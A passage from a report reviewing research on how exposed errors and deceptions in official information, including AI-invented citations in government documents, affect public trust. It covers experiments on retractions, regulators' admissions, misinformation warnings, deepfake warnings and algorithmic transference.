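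Several results suggest that parents were responding to the Taliban's version of the story. Vaccination fell more for girls than for boys, which fits the rumour that the vaccine was meant to sterilise girls. It also fell more where many people got their news from religious leaders and supported the Taliban. The study can't separate the effect of the revelation from that of the propaganda, since the Taliban intensified their campaign as soon as they had the story. But they had attacked vaccines for years before 2011, and many parents in these districts had vaccinated their children anyway, so the revelation probably made the old rumours much easier to believe.

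### Why Argentines corrected and Pakistanis refused

Argentines knew that the government wanted inflation to look low and that its figures were therefore too low, and independent estimates showed by how much. Pakistani parents had no comparable information. The CIA had hidden a purpose that few would have imagined, so parents had no way to estimate the chance that the next vaccinator was hiding something too.

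Argentines could also check official inflation figures against their weekly food shopping, which showed them roughly how fast prices were rising, although memory is an unreliable guide. Parents learn almost nothing about a vaccine from giving it to their children, because most children stay healthy with or without it. Many parents in the affected districts also got their news from the clerics who were spreading the rumours.

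Part of the difference may come from what the researchers measured. An estimate of inflation can move by any amount, but a parent either accepts a vaccination or refuses it. Suppose two parents vaccinate only if they are at least 80% sure the vaccine is safe. One starts at 95% and the other at 85%, and the scandal lowers both by 10 points. The first, now at 85%, still vaccinates, but the second, at 75%, refuses. Some Pakistani refusals could therefore reflect a modest discount, like the one in Argentina, among parents who already had doubts.

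High stakes are a less convincing explanation. Parents feared that the vaccine would permanently harm their children, but refusing it also exposed them to polio. Fear could lead parents to refuse only once they believed the vaccine was more dangerous than polio, and high stakes don't explain that belief.

Earlier distrust does not lead to refusal on its own either. Most of the Argentine participants had not voted for the government, yet they still used its figures. In China, the people who lost trust were those who had trusted officials most, whereas in Pakistan the losses were largest among communities sympathetic to the state's enemies. But these Pakistani communities had also had some trust before the scandal, since many parents there had been vaccinating their children. They differed because people they trusted told them what the scandal meant. In a summary of the study, Martinez-Bravo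 and Stegmann likewise concluded that groups who want to spread mistrust can magnify the doubts such events raise.

The two cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. The evidence on propaganda is the strongest, because it comes from comparing districts within Pakistan. The other explanations rest on comparing a poll about prices in one country with children's vaccination cards in another.

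### When the fault is careless use of AI

Bárcenas, the Chinese officials, the Argentine government and the CIA all acted deliberately, whereas most of the people behind the AI fabrications apparently did not. The best precedent for an accidental error in official information comes from Ecuador, where a software fault made the published inflation rate wrong for several months. In his comment on Cavallo and colleagues' paper, Nagel described research showing that the error substantially affected how much inflation people expected. This shows how much people rely on official figures before they know of a fault, but not how much they trusted the statistics office afterwards.

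Carelessness should generally do less damage than deceit, but an AI fabrication could still cause a larger fall in trust than the half-point fall in Spain. The Bárcenas affair was about secret payments and gave nobody a particular reason to doubt a government report. An invented source is a smaller offence, but it is much more direct evidence that a department's documents may be wrong.

Carelessness also makes it harder to know which documents to doubt. Argentines could guess which figures their government wanted to falsify and reasonably worry less about the rest. But an official who doesn't check AI output can put an invented source into a dull technical annex as easily as into a controversial policy, so readers can judge a document better by who checked it than by who benefits from it.

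Argentines could correct the official inflation rate by adding 10 points, but readers have no similar way to correct a fabricated citation. They can look for the cited source, find other evidence for the claim, or stop relying on the claim. If they don't have time for any of these, they can only trust the whole document a little less. That is easy enough when they are forming an opinion about a policy, but harder when they have to either follow the document's advice or reject it.

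An official's innocent mistake may still reduce trust in other documents if somebody has an interest in attributing it to a worse motive. The CIA did use a vaccination campaign for spying, and the Taliban cited this to support the false claim that vaccines sterilised children. Political opponents could similarly present a careless reference list as proof that a ministry invents its evidence.

By these standards, an invented source in official vaccine advice would be especially dangerous. Many countries already have organised opponents of vaccination whose followers trust them. Parents can't judge the advice from experience, and at each appointment they have to accept or refuse the vaccine. A transport strategy with a fabricated citation has few of these features, and most readers could doubt it slightly without changing what they do.

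## What a correction does to belief and to trust

When someone finds an invented source in a document, the body that published it can correct part of the document or retract all of it. Either should make readers' beliefs more accurate, but may also lower their trust by revealing a mistake they would otherwise have missed. The most direct tests of this trade-off come from journalism.

### A news outlet retracts its own story

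Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, in *The Corrections Dilemma*, tested a retraction on 2,862 Americans in October 2021. They adapted a real case in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) and The New York Times reported a man's claim that he had been an executioner for ISIS, and later retracted their stories.

Participants first saw an imitation Twitter feed in which CBC announced the story among four unrelated posts. They rated how accurate the claim was and how much they trusted CBC, both on four-point scales. They then saw one of five versions of a second feed, chosen at random. One group read nothing more about the story. Another saw CBC admit that its reporting "fell short of our standards", and a third saw a critic ask why the two organisations had published such an unreliable source. The last two groups saw both messages, in opposite orders. Everyone then repeated both ratings.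 The table shows how each group differed from the one that read nothing more.

| What people saw | Accuracy of belief | Trust in CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| The critic's post | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| The retraction, then the critic | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| The critic, then the retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The retraction improved the accuracy of people's beliefs far more than it reduced their trust. Only 19% of people who saw the retraction still thought the claim at least somewhat accurate, compared with 53% of those who saw the critic and 63% of those who saw neither. Accuracy rose by 0.91 standard deviations, while trust fell by 0.12. That fall in trust, 0.11 points, is equivalent to one person in nine moving down a single step, for example from "fair amount" of trust to "not very much".

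Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, argued that an outlet gains nothing by keeping quiet. "You're going to take the hit anyway," he said in News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023). His experiment supports this only in part. Trust fell when the critic raised the problem, and the difference between that drop and the one after CBC's retraction could be due to chance. But among people who had already seen the critic's post, a retraction lowered trust in CBC by another 0.08 points. Saying nothing would therefore have been better for an outlet's ratings over the next few minutes.

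The critic's post, though, only questioned the source without saying that the story was false, so many people learned of the error only from CBC. A critic with proof might have done as much damage as the retraction did. Reporters who expose fabricated references usually have proof, because they can show that a cited article does not exist.

Republicans who saw only the critic's post did not change their beliefs, but CBC's own retraction made Republicans' beliefs more accurate by about 0.73 points, compared with 0.95 for everyone else. A government's supporters might similarly dismiss a newspaper's report of invented sources but accept the ministry's own statement.

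Trust in CBC fell most among people who trusted the media in general. The estimates imply a drop of roughly a third of a point among those with a great deal of trust in the media and no drop among those with none. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because trust that starts very low cannot fall much further.

The experiment measured trust in CBC, the outlet at fault, a few minutes after the retraction, and most Americans know little about CBC. Only about half of the participants could identify the posts they had just seen, so the effects on attentive readers were probably larger. Freitag and colleagues also asked about trust in four other news organisations, including the Associated Press. A fall in those ratings would have been direct evidence that one outlet's retraction can reduce trust in others, but the paper does not report whether they changed.

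### Why a retraction leaves some belief behind

Some of the 19% who still believed the CBC story may have found its claim plausible even without seeing the story. The experiment had no group that never saw it, so the results can't show how much of the story's influence survived the retraction. Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis avoided this problem in *Retractions: Updating from Complex Information* by giving people a task in which the correct belief is known exactly.

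Participants had to guess the colour of a "truth ball", which was equally likely to be blue or yellow. The computer put it in a box with four "noise balls", two of each colour. It then drew a ball, showed its colour and put it back, without revealing whether it was the truth ball. Three of the five balls are blue if the truth ball is blue, and two are if it is yellow. One blue draw should therefore raise a participant's belief that the truth ball is blue from 50% to 60%, and a second to about 69%.

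The participant could next see another draw or learn whether an earlier one was noise. Suppose the computer reveals that one of the two blue draws was a noise ball. That draw gave no information about the truth ball, so her belief should go back to 60%. A new yellow draw should have exactly the same effect, because it cancels one of the blue ones.

A retraction moved the beliefs of the 366 people who played the main version only about half as far as an equivalent new draw, even though they earned more for accurate answers. On average, it left their beliefs 3.2 percentage points away from where they would have been had they never seen the retracted draw.

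Gonçalves and colleagues think participants failed to learn because retractions are harder to reason about. Politics and loyalty can't explain the failure, since the task was about coloured balls. A yellow ball is by itself evidence about the truth ball, but to use the message "that draw was noise", a participant has to remember the draw's colour and work out what to undo. Participants took longer over retractions and made larger errors. They did better when the computer retracted the latest draw, perhaps because they could return to their previous answer.

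Similarly, learning that a cited study does not exist removes a reason to believe the claim it supported, but doesn't show that the claim is false. If readers behave like the participants, they will lose only part of the confidence that the citation gave them. A correction should therefore work better if it includes direct evidence. For the American teen pregnancy grants, for example, the health department could tell readers that the real articles do not support its claims, instead of just deleting the footnotes.

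The experiment is an imperfect comparison because nobody was to blame for a noise ball. An invented source also shows that an author was careless, which may make readers doubt unrelated claims. People in the experiment kept too much belief in retracted evidence. After a real exposure, readers could do the same and also become too suspicious of the rest of the document.

In two experiments with 6,983 people, *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* found that the effect of fact-checks on beliefs largely faded within two weeks, although reminders made it last longer. Freitag and colleagues did not follow up with their participants, so nobody knows whether CBC's loss of trust outlasted the gain in accuracy. If it did, the trade-off would be worse than the immediate results suggest.

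### Distrust of the person who corrects

Journalists who reveal a fabrication can lose trust too. *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* (Dolan, 2024) describes two studies by Randy Stein and Caroline Meyersohn, each with 691 participants. Participants rated several claims, then read a journalist's article confirming or debunking one of them. They distrusted the journalist more after a debunking, even when they had already suspected the claim was false. They also wanted more evidence for a debunking and were more likely to think the journalist was exploiting the issue.

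Stein stressed that the studies did not cover outlets correcting their own errors. The studies are therefore better evidence of how people might see News24, which exposed the South African references, than of how they might see the ministry that published them.

This distrust can spill over to the news media as a whole. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* (2023) reports two experiments in Chile with 1,472 people. Fact-checks of political claims made beliefs more accurate, whatever their format. But people who read them trusted the news less than the comparison groups did and saw the media as more biased, even though the journalists had corrected someone else's falsehood. The effect was stronger when the fact-check contradicted a falsehood that suited the reader's own politics.

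Fact-checking does not always reduce trust in journalists. *Beyond Belief Correction* cites earlier evidence that it can increase trust in the media in some circumstances. In *The fact-checking dilemma*, Aruguete, Calvo and Ventura (2025) found that fact-checks in Argentina improved the fact-checker's reputation but also made it look politically biased. The Chilean results also show a perception of bias. After an exposure, a government's supporters may distrust the newspaper instead of the document, which is harder to do if the ministry openly confirms the fault.

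### When regulators admit mistakes

Most evidence about public bodies comes from regulators. In December 2015 the Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, announced that banks had made serious mistakes when reviewing complex contracts they had sold to businesses, and that it had not supervised the review strictly enough. In June 2016 it issued a press release about an independent report that was highly critical of its conduct.

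Grimmelikhuijsen, De Vries and Zijlstra (2018) knew in advance when the press release would appear, so for *Breaking bad news without breaking trust* they surveyed 819 people five days before it and 564 of the same people two days after. Before the second survey, participants read the press release, one of three news articles about the affair, or nothing.

On a five-point scale, ratings of the regulator's competence fell by 0.22 points among people who read nothing, since many had already seen the news. The drop was detectably larger, at about 0.5 points, among people who read a journalist's article. Among those who read the regulator's own press release, it was 0.26 points, which was not detectably larger than among people who read nothing. Neither text significantly reduced ratings of the regulator's honesty or goodwill.

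The result does not prove that candour protects trust. In the press release, the regulator apologised and concentrated on improvements, whereas the articles concentrated on what had gone wrong, and one called the affair a "comedy of errors". Readers of the press release may have thought better of the regulator because it was open about the failure or because it said less about it. The participants also came from the regulator's consumer panel, which was 81% male with an average age of 61, and one of the researchers worked for the regulator. The announcement prompted the newspaper coverage, and when a ministry reveals its own fault, most people will probably read the press account rather than the ministry's statement.

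Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025), in *Damage control*, compared several ways of responding to bad news. They showed a representative sample of 1,568 Danes invented news stories about failures by regulators of food safety, data protection and finance. The stories described people poisoned by pesticide on broccoli, patients' data stolen by hackers from an unsecured hospital server, and excessive fees caused by a bank's computer fault.

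Some stories mentioned no response from the regulator. In others, the regulator refused to comment, admitted the problem or accepted responsibility. When it admitted the problem, it added either that it had worked within acceptable standards or that it lacked resources. When it accepted responsibility, it either apologised or said it had assigned more staff. The table shows average trust in the regulator on a scale from 1 to 7.

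| Failure | No response mentioned | Refused to comment | Admitted the problem | Accepted responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety | 3.92 | 3.56 | 3.93 | 4.03 |
| Data protection | 3.29 | 3.21 | 3.40 | 3.68 |
| Finance | 3.38 | 3.08 | 3.64 | 3.58 |

Accepting responsibility produced significantly more trust than refusing to comment in all three cases, by about half a point, but not significantly more than merely admitting the problem. Of the four answers, promising more staff and saying that the regulator had kept to acceptable standards beat a refusal to comment most often, more often than an apology did. In a fourth story, in which the financial regulator had been too strict, no response made a significant difference.

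CBC lost trust when it admitted a fault, while the Danish regulators did better by admitting one than by refusing to comment. The likely reason is that the Danish participants had already read about the failure, so the admission gave them little further bad news. In the CBC experiment, most people learned from the retraction that the story was unreliable. If that explanation is right, an admission reduces trust when it reveals a fault and can preserve trust when the public already knows about it. For almost all of the official bodies exposed since 2025, the public already knew, because outsiders had found the fabrications first.

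In the Danish results, trust was not significantly lower when the story included no response than when it included an admission, except in the data protection case. This gives some support to a press office that considers it safest to make no statement and hope nobody asks for one. But reporters who have found invented references will normally ask for a comment, and will report a refusal.

### Errors in official statistics

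National statistics offices regularly correct their own publications, so they ought to be a good source of evidence. But in *Trust and official statistics*, a review for the British statistics regulator, Rodgers (2026) found research on trust in official statistics "relatively sparse" and had to draw largely on studies of trust in governments, scientists and the media.

Recent errors at Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) could help fill the gap. In March 2025 it stopped publishing its producer price indices because of a fault in its calculations. It then admitted that incorrect vehicle tax data had made April's inflation rate too high. Dojan reported in *Trust in ONS data 'very low'* that several people in financial services felt they could no longer rely on ONS figures alone. They are among the heaviest users of those figures, but a few dissatisfied professionals can't show how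 trust changed even within their industry.

In a 2023 survey by the research organisation NatCen, 87% of respondents said they trusted the ONS. The figure was the same in 2021, according to Research Live's *Trust in official stats remains high, report finds* (2024). Both results predate the errors of 2025, so they provide a baseline but don't show the errors' effect. A comparison with later surveys would also have to allow for other reasons to distrust statistics. Almost half of those who distrusted them in the NatCen survey thought that politicians misrepresented the figures, The Independent reported, and a statistics office can't remove that suspicion by correcting its own mistakes.

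The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Maintaining and restoring quality* criticised the ONS for not telling the public enough about the growing difficulties with its surveys. By November 2025 one of the ONS's directors was speaking openly of "a failure of leadership" and of damaged trust, in a speech published as ONS's *DataIQ World Congress*. Other things changed as the office became more open, so even if trust recovered, it would be hard to attribute the recovery to that openness.

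For health advice, most of the evidence is about what people say they want. Verasight's *Admitting past mistakes would build trust in public health* reports a poll of 1,000 American adults in November 2025, and its title gives the main conclusion. Such answers are a poor guide to how people react to an actual admission. Freitag and colleagues cite surveys where people said they valued news organisations that admit mistakes, but also a Swedish experiment where adding a correction to a story did not make readers trust it more. The correction was about the cost of a water park, so perhaps few readers cared.

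### Open correction, silent replacement and "formatting errors"

A ministry that has published a report with invented sources can say plainly that the sources do not exist, replace the file without telling anyone, or describe the problem as a formatting error. The experiments above cover parts of this choice.

| Comparison | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction or no correction | Tested on a news outlet by Freitag and colleagues | Much more accurate beliefs, slightly less trust |
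| Retraction or silence after criticism | Tested in the same experiment | More accurate beliefs, 0.08 points less trust |
| A regulator's own account or a newspaper's | Tested by Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues, with different content in each | Less harm from the regulator's account |
| Accepting responsibility or refusing to comment | Tested on invented failures by Aleksovska and colleagues | About half a point more trust out of 7 |
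| Open correction or silent replacement | Inferred | Depends on the chance of discovery |
| Plain admission or "formatting error" | Inferred | Depends on whether readers find out |

Silent replacement differs from refusing to comment because it may leave readers unaware that anything was wrong. If nobody notices the change, the ministry loses no trust, but anyone who read the first version continues to rely on a source that does not exist. If somebody does notice, the ministry has to explain both the error and the concealment. Suppose that being caught loses the ministry twice as much trust as an open correction would. Silent replacement would then protect trust only if the chance of discovery were below one half. Once a reporter has asked about the references, discovery is almost certain, so silent replacement no longer protects even trust in the ministry.

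Calling invented sources "formatting errors" would probably stop readers from correcting their beliefs. The term implies that a real study has the wrong date or a broken link, which gives readers no reason to doubt the claim it supports. To discount the study, they would need to know that it does not exist, and the label does not tell them. In an experiment, even a retraction that stated the fault exactly had only about half the effect it should have had.

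How playing down a failure affects trust is harder to predict. Danish regulators who played down a failure by saying they had kept to acceptable standards did significantly better in the food and finance cases than those who refused to comment. A ministry might likewise reassure people who read only its statement. But the Danish participants had no way to check the regulator's defence, whereas anyone can search for an article the ministry cited. Readers who search for a missing article will find that the ministry was careless with its sources and then misleading about them. The misleading statement gives them a much better reason than the carelessness to doubt the ministry's other documents, including those without references to check.

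## When warnings about fakes make people doubt true material

News that a ministry cited invented sources also reminds readers that fakes exist. This reminder is useful if readers then reject more fabricated documents and still believe genuine ones. In several experiments, general warnings made people doubt true material too, but some fact-checks and training helped them tell true material from false.

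### Believing less or judging better

Suppose a warning lowers belief in false items from 40% to 30% and belief in true ones from 70% to 60%. People have become more sceptical, but the gap is still 30 points, so they are no better at telling true items from false ones.

Psychologists often separate these effects with signal detection theory. They convert each percentage into a z-score, its position on a bell curve. Sensitivity, a measure of discernment, is

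z(share of true items believed) − z(share of false items believed).

In the example, the difference between the two z-scores is 0.78 both before the warning (0.524 − (−0.253)) and after it (0.253 − (−0.524)). Response bias, the general tendency to believe or disbelieve, is minus the average of the two z-scores. It moves from −0.14, a slight lean towards belief, to +0.14, an equal lean towards disbelief. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) used this method to check that labels on AI-generated images had not simply made people more suspicious of every post.

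The harm from general scepticism depends on how common fakes are. If 50 of 1,000 documents contain fabrications, the warning in the example leads people to reject 5 more of those documents and 95 more genuine ones. Some extra doubt may still be reasonable if people had badly underestimated the number of fakes.

### Warnings about misinformation

In 2022 researchers compared common responses to misinformation (false information of any kind) in experiments with 2,008 Americans, 2,147 Poles and 1,972 people in Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page, which were fact-checks, tips for judging the news, or news coverage of misinformation. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two invented ones on a four-point scale. The table shows how the American groups differed from a control group.

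| What Americans saw | Belief in false statements | Belief in true statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check focused on who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check focused on the claim itself | −0.37 | No significant change |
| Tips for spotting misinformation | −0.14 | No significant change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No significant change | −0.10 |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
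| News coverage adding that misinformation is rare | −0.27 | −0.13 |

Of these messages, ordinary news coverage is the closest to a story about AI fabrications, and it produced almost exactly the pattern in the worked example. Only the two fact-checks made Americans better at telling true from false. In Poland, four of the six messages lowered belief in true statements, by 0.13 to 0.16 points, and ordinary news coverage made people worse at telling true from false. None of the effects in Hong Kong was significant, perhaps because the participants there were younger.

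These effects were small and brief. A fall of 0.13 points is about a fifth of a standard deviation in the American sample, and all the effects had disappeared when the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later. Most of the messages also did not change trust in institutions, including scientists, journalists and the government. People can evidently become more doubtful about particular statements without losing trust in the institutions that usually supply them.

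Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023) explained in *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* why a warning might have this effect. According to one theory of deception, people assume that others are honest until something makes them suspicious. They cite a review of many experiments in which people recognised 61% of true statements as honest but only 47% of lies as deceptive. A warning may make people suspicious enough to drop this assumption for true statements as well as false ones.

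They tested the idea on 1,305 Americans in January 2022. Each participant read one of five texts:

- a false article, which either denied that humans cause climate change or claimed that a corrupt elite controls the media
- the same false article followed by a fact-check
- a warning that misinformation is widespread
- a notice that misinformation is only a small part of the news
- an unrelated article about the restoration of a painting.

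Participants then rated the credibility of four accurate news headlines from 0 to 100. Those who had read the warning, or only the false article, gave the headlines significantly lower ratings than those who had read about the painting. But people who read the false article and then the fact-check rated the headlines about as highly as the painting group. A news story that exposes a fabricated document resembles this last case, since readers learn of the falsehood and the correction together.

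The experiment included only true headlines, so it measures how much a warning made people doubt true news but can't show whether the warning also helped them reject false news. Van der Meer and colleagues chose this design partly because it is closer to real life, where they estimate that less than 1% of the news people see is misinformation.

The notice that misinformation is rare gave mixed results. People who read it rated the headlines higher than those who read the warning, but no higher than the painting group did. In the three-country experiment, adding similar context to news coverage did not prevent the loss of belief in true statements. Van der Meer and colleagues also cite a study in which statistics on how little misinformation people consume made participants think misinformation was more common. So a journalist who adds that most government reports are sound may not reassure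 readers.

Two of the same researchers later found much weaker effects. In *Striking the balance between fake and real* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026; first published online in 2023), 1,105 Americans judged eight true and eight false statements after reading one of four messages or an unrelated article. Two messages warned about misinformation, one in general and one about the war in Ukraine. The other two covered the same topics but stressed that most news can be trusted. None of the messages significantly changed belief in either kind of statement.

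The researchers then ran an unplanned analysis of whether the effects depended on trust in the media. Only the general warning reduced belief in true statements. The estimates imply that it did so among people who trusted the media least, had little effect at an average level of trust, and increased belief among those who trusted the media most. This is weak evidence because the researchers chose the analysis after the main result failed, but if the pattern is real, general warnings do the most harm among people who already have little trust in the media.

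### Warnings about deepfakes

Researchers have tested warnings about AI-made material mainly with deepfakes, which are realistic images, video or audio of things that never happened. The best-known experiments date from 2020 or earlier, when few people had seen a political deepfake.

In one study, 2,005 people in Britain watched a 2018 deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Some saw a 4-second or 26-second cut that did not reveal the fake. Others saw the full video, which shows the comedian Jordan Peele impersonating Obama and ends with a warning about deepfakes. About 15% to 17% of each group believed that Obama had made the insult, so the revelation did not reduce outright deception. But 35% and 37% of those who saw the short cuts were unsure, compared with 28% of those who saw the full video.

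People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less, by 0.175 points on a four-point scale. The short clips left only about 8 or 9 more people in every 100 unsure than the full video did, so their estimated effect on average trust was only 0.015 points. The researchers could not assign people to be unsure, so something else might explain their lower trust. Every group saw a deepfake, so the study can't show whether the full video lowered trust too. It does suggest that people are less confused when they learn exactly what was fake and how it was made.

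A vague warning had a much larger effect in Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. In their first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw a real recording and half saw a deepfake. Half of each group also saw a notice above the video saying that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. The notice did not say whether this video was fake.

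Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the video was fake, on a seven-point scale. The notice raised agreement by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real recording. The difference between these effects could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the notice helped participants tell the deepfake from the real recording.

In the second experiment, Ternovski and colleagues showed 1,925 people a 2002 recording of a real politician, the Republican Mitt Romney, promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The notice raised the share who thought the recording was fake from 24% to 35%. Although participants had just watched Romney make this promise, the notice also reduced the share who said he had ever supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points.

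These effects are large, but the conditions favoured them. The notice appeared directly above the video, participants answered within minutes, and both politicians said something surprising. Official documents are usually much less surprising and rarely carry a warning at the top. The researchers also cautioned that other ways of informing people about deepfakes might not increase disbelief in real videos.

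Nobody seems to have directly repeated these experiments with current AI-generated video, but several studies from 2025 used still images and show that warnings about fakes have become more accurate. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), people were barely better than chance at telling AI-generated portraits from real ones, and they improved little with practice. People who hear that fakes are common but can't recognise them can only doubt everything or ignore the warning.

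### Training that improves judgment

Teaching people what to look for can work better. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) gave Americans one of five short lessons or none, then asked them to sort 5 real images from 10 deepfakes. After excluding careless answers, they had 1,112 participants in the first study and 561 in a second, whose analysis they preregistered. The table shows the results for four of the lessons, with the first study's figure before the second's. The gap is the share of real images that people took to be real minus the share of fakes they took to be real.

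| Lesson | Real images believed | Fakes believed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0%, 83.3% | 38.7%, 31.5% | 45.3, 51.8 |
| Written tips on common errors | 83.0%, 77.7% | 31.2%, 20.2% | 51.8, 57.5 |
| The same tips with example images | 80.0%, 83.1% | 25.7%, 18.9% | 54.3, 64.2 |
| A game of finding the errors | 81.4%, 74.8% | 34.3%, 22.3% | 47.1, 52.5 |
| Practice with feedback | 84.3%, 85.0% | 40.0%, 30.8% | 44.3, 54.2 |

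Tips with example images clearly helped people tell real images from fakes. In both studies, people rejected many more fakes and still believed at least 80% of the real images. The game did much worse in the second study. Players rejected more fakes but also more real images, by almost the same amount, so their ability to tell the two apart hardly changed.

Geissler and colleagues concluded that their lessons did not increase scepticism about real images, but their evidence does not rule out an increase. They tested whether any increase was smaller than five points, and none of the lessons passed this test in either study. For the illustrated tips in the first study, the results are compatible with an increase of up to nine points. Most of the lessons' benefits had faded two weeks later, although the illustrated tips still helped in the second study.

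A small loss of belief in real images can matter a great deal when fakes are rare, because it applies to many more items. In the first study, people who saw the illustrated tips believed 13 percentage points fewer of the fakes and 4 points fewer of the real images. If the same changes applied to 1,000 documents of which 50 were fabricated, readers would reject 6 or 7 more fabricated documents and 38 more genuine ones. The second study found almost no loss of belief in real images, so the true loss may be close to zero, but researchers need to measure it precisely because a few points can make this much difference.

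Other training has improved people's judgment of both fake and real images. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports that a few worked examples raised people's accuracy on AI-generated images from 42% to 56% and on real images from 78% to 82%. Hameleers and van der Meer also cite a study in the United States and India in which short tips on spotting false news helped people tell it from true news. But they also cite a reanalysis of online games that teach the tricks of misinformation, which found that the games lowered belief in false headlines but did not help players distinguish them from true ones.

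### Why some messages improve discernment

The results differ partly because some messages identify a particular falsehood and others only warn that falsehoods exist. Fact-checks improved discernment in the American part of the three-country experiment, and Van der Meer and colleagues found that a general warning lowered belief in accurate headlines but a fact-check did not. But in the Polish part of the three-country experiment, the fact-check focused on the claim reduced belief in true statements by 0.16 points, as much as any other message did.

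The examples people see during training also seem to matter. Geissler and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which repeated lessons on the flaws in AI-generated faces made people more likely to call any face synthetic. The researchers who ran it suspected this was because the lessons contained no real faces. In Geissler and colleagues' own study, the only lesson that included real images was practice with feedback. People who received it were at least as good at recognising real images as those who had no lesson, but no better at spotting fakes, perhaps because ten practice images were too few.

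When most items in a test are fake, the overall score can hide how often sceptical participants reject true material. Two thirds of the images in Geissler and colleagues' test were fake, so a participant who called every image fake would have got 67% right. The same strategy would get most government reports wrong, since most are presumably genuine. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting results for true and false items separately, as Geissler and colleagues did.

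Finally, people need an effective way to tell fakes from genuine material. The notice in Ternovski and colleagues' experiments gave viewers a reason to be suspicious but no way to check whether what they saw was real. Geissler and colleagues' fifth lesson, which explained how AI generates images, did not significantly improve detection. Tips about distorted hands and impossible shadows helped, but they will become less useful as image generators improve.

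Readers of official documents can look up the cited sources, which is a more durable check. Unlike vague suspicion, it can also confirm that a reference is genuine. But few people bother to do it, as Ding and colleagues found with chatbot answers.

### Two kinds of headline

A headline such as "AI fakes in government reports" has most of the features of the warnings that did harm. It leaves out which reports are faulty, how many are sound and how to tell the difference. Readers can therefore apply it to any report they see next, including a genuine one from another department. If the experiments are a good guide, they will believe slightly less of everything for a few days and be no better at recognising a fabricated source.

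News24's headline about South Africa named the draft AI policy and said that its references were fictitious, which is closer to a fact-check than a vague headline would be. The article also gave the number of references checked and the number found to be invented, so readers could see that most had not been shown to be false. It named the *AI Policy Journal*, which readers could look up themselves, learning a method that works on other documents.

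Stories about a specific case often also include a vague warning. Journalists often present a new case as one of a series, as Paoli did with Deloitte's Canadian report. The comparison is fair, but a reader who remembers only that "it has happened again" gets much the same message as someone who saw the vague headline.

Nobody seems to have tested these headlines on readers of official documents. The experiments mostly used short statements, headlines or images, often without a source, whereas a government report carries the name of a body that readers already trust or distrust. The vague headline would probably reduce trust most in a report from an unfamiliar agency, because readers would have little else to judge it by.

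## Whether an AI system's error spreads further than a person's

News reports usually blame AI for these fabrications, and this blame may affect how far doubt spreads. In experiments, people generalise one AI system's error to other AI systems more than they generalise one person's error to other people. Researchers call this algorithmic transference.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) tested whether people generalize more from an algorithm's error than from a person's, in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In the first, 205 Americans read a news article about a woman in Arkansas with cerebral palsy. The state had given her 56 hours of home care a week, then cut this to 32 after recalculating her needs. Half of the participants read that an algorithm had done the recalculation, and half read that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an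 algorithm employed by Kentucky was to miscalculate disability benefits, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), and the second group rated the same for a person employed by Kentucky. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

That gap is about a third of a standard deviation. The table shows similar results from three more of the studies.

| Failure in the article | Participants | Another algorithm | Another person |
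|---|---|---|---|
| Disability care in Arkansas | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Welfare payments in Britain | 300 people matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Fraud checks in Michigan | 202 people trained or working in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits in Michigan | 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 |

### Why AI systems might seem alike

People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Longoni and colleagues argue that people treat AI systems as such a group, and so take one system's failure as evidence about the others. In the last study in the table, participants rated the similarity of either the algorithms or the people doing such work across the country. Algorithms scored 5.60 out of 7 and people 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected errors. But participants rated similarity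 after predicting the second failure, so some may have called the algorithms similar to justify their prediction.

In a stronger test, the researchers made the systems seem less alike by telling some of 403 participants that states used different contractors and that their algorithms shared "very few similarities". Participants who weren't told this rated another algorithm at 5.28 and another person at 4.39. Among those who were, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers described the differences so emphatically that they came close to telling participants to ignore the first failure. A ministry that merely mentions using different software from its neighbour would probably have a smaller effect.

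Knowing more about AI did not seem to help. The technology workers generalised about as much as everyone else, and scores on a 16-question quiz about AI and algorithms made no difference. In another study, discomfort with new technology did make a difference. The gap was statistically significant only among people whose discomfort score was above 3.17 out of 5, a threshold slightly below the average of 3.41.

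*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same asymmetry in four experiments, but attributes it instead to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different remedies. If people think all AI systems are alike, an agency should explain how its own differs. If they think AI can't learn, the agency should show that somebody has fixed the fault. Longoni and colleagues cite earlier research that supports the second explanation. After seeing bad advice, people lost more confidence in an algorithm than in a human adviser, unless the algorithm could learn.

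Longoni and colleagues thought the generalisation was probably unwarranted, because government agencies build their own systems or buy them from various contractors. This argument is weaker for chatbots. Deloitte's Australian staff and the South African officials both used OpenAI's models, and any language model can invent a reference. Another office may still check the output more carefully.

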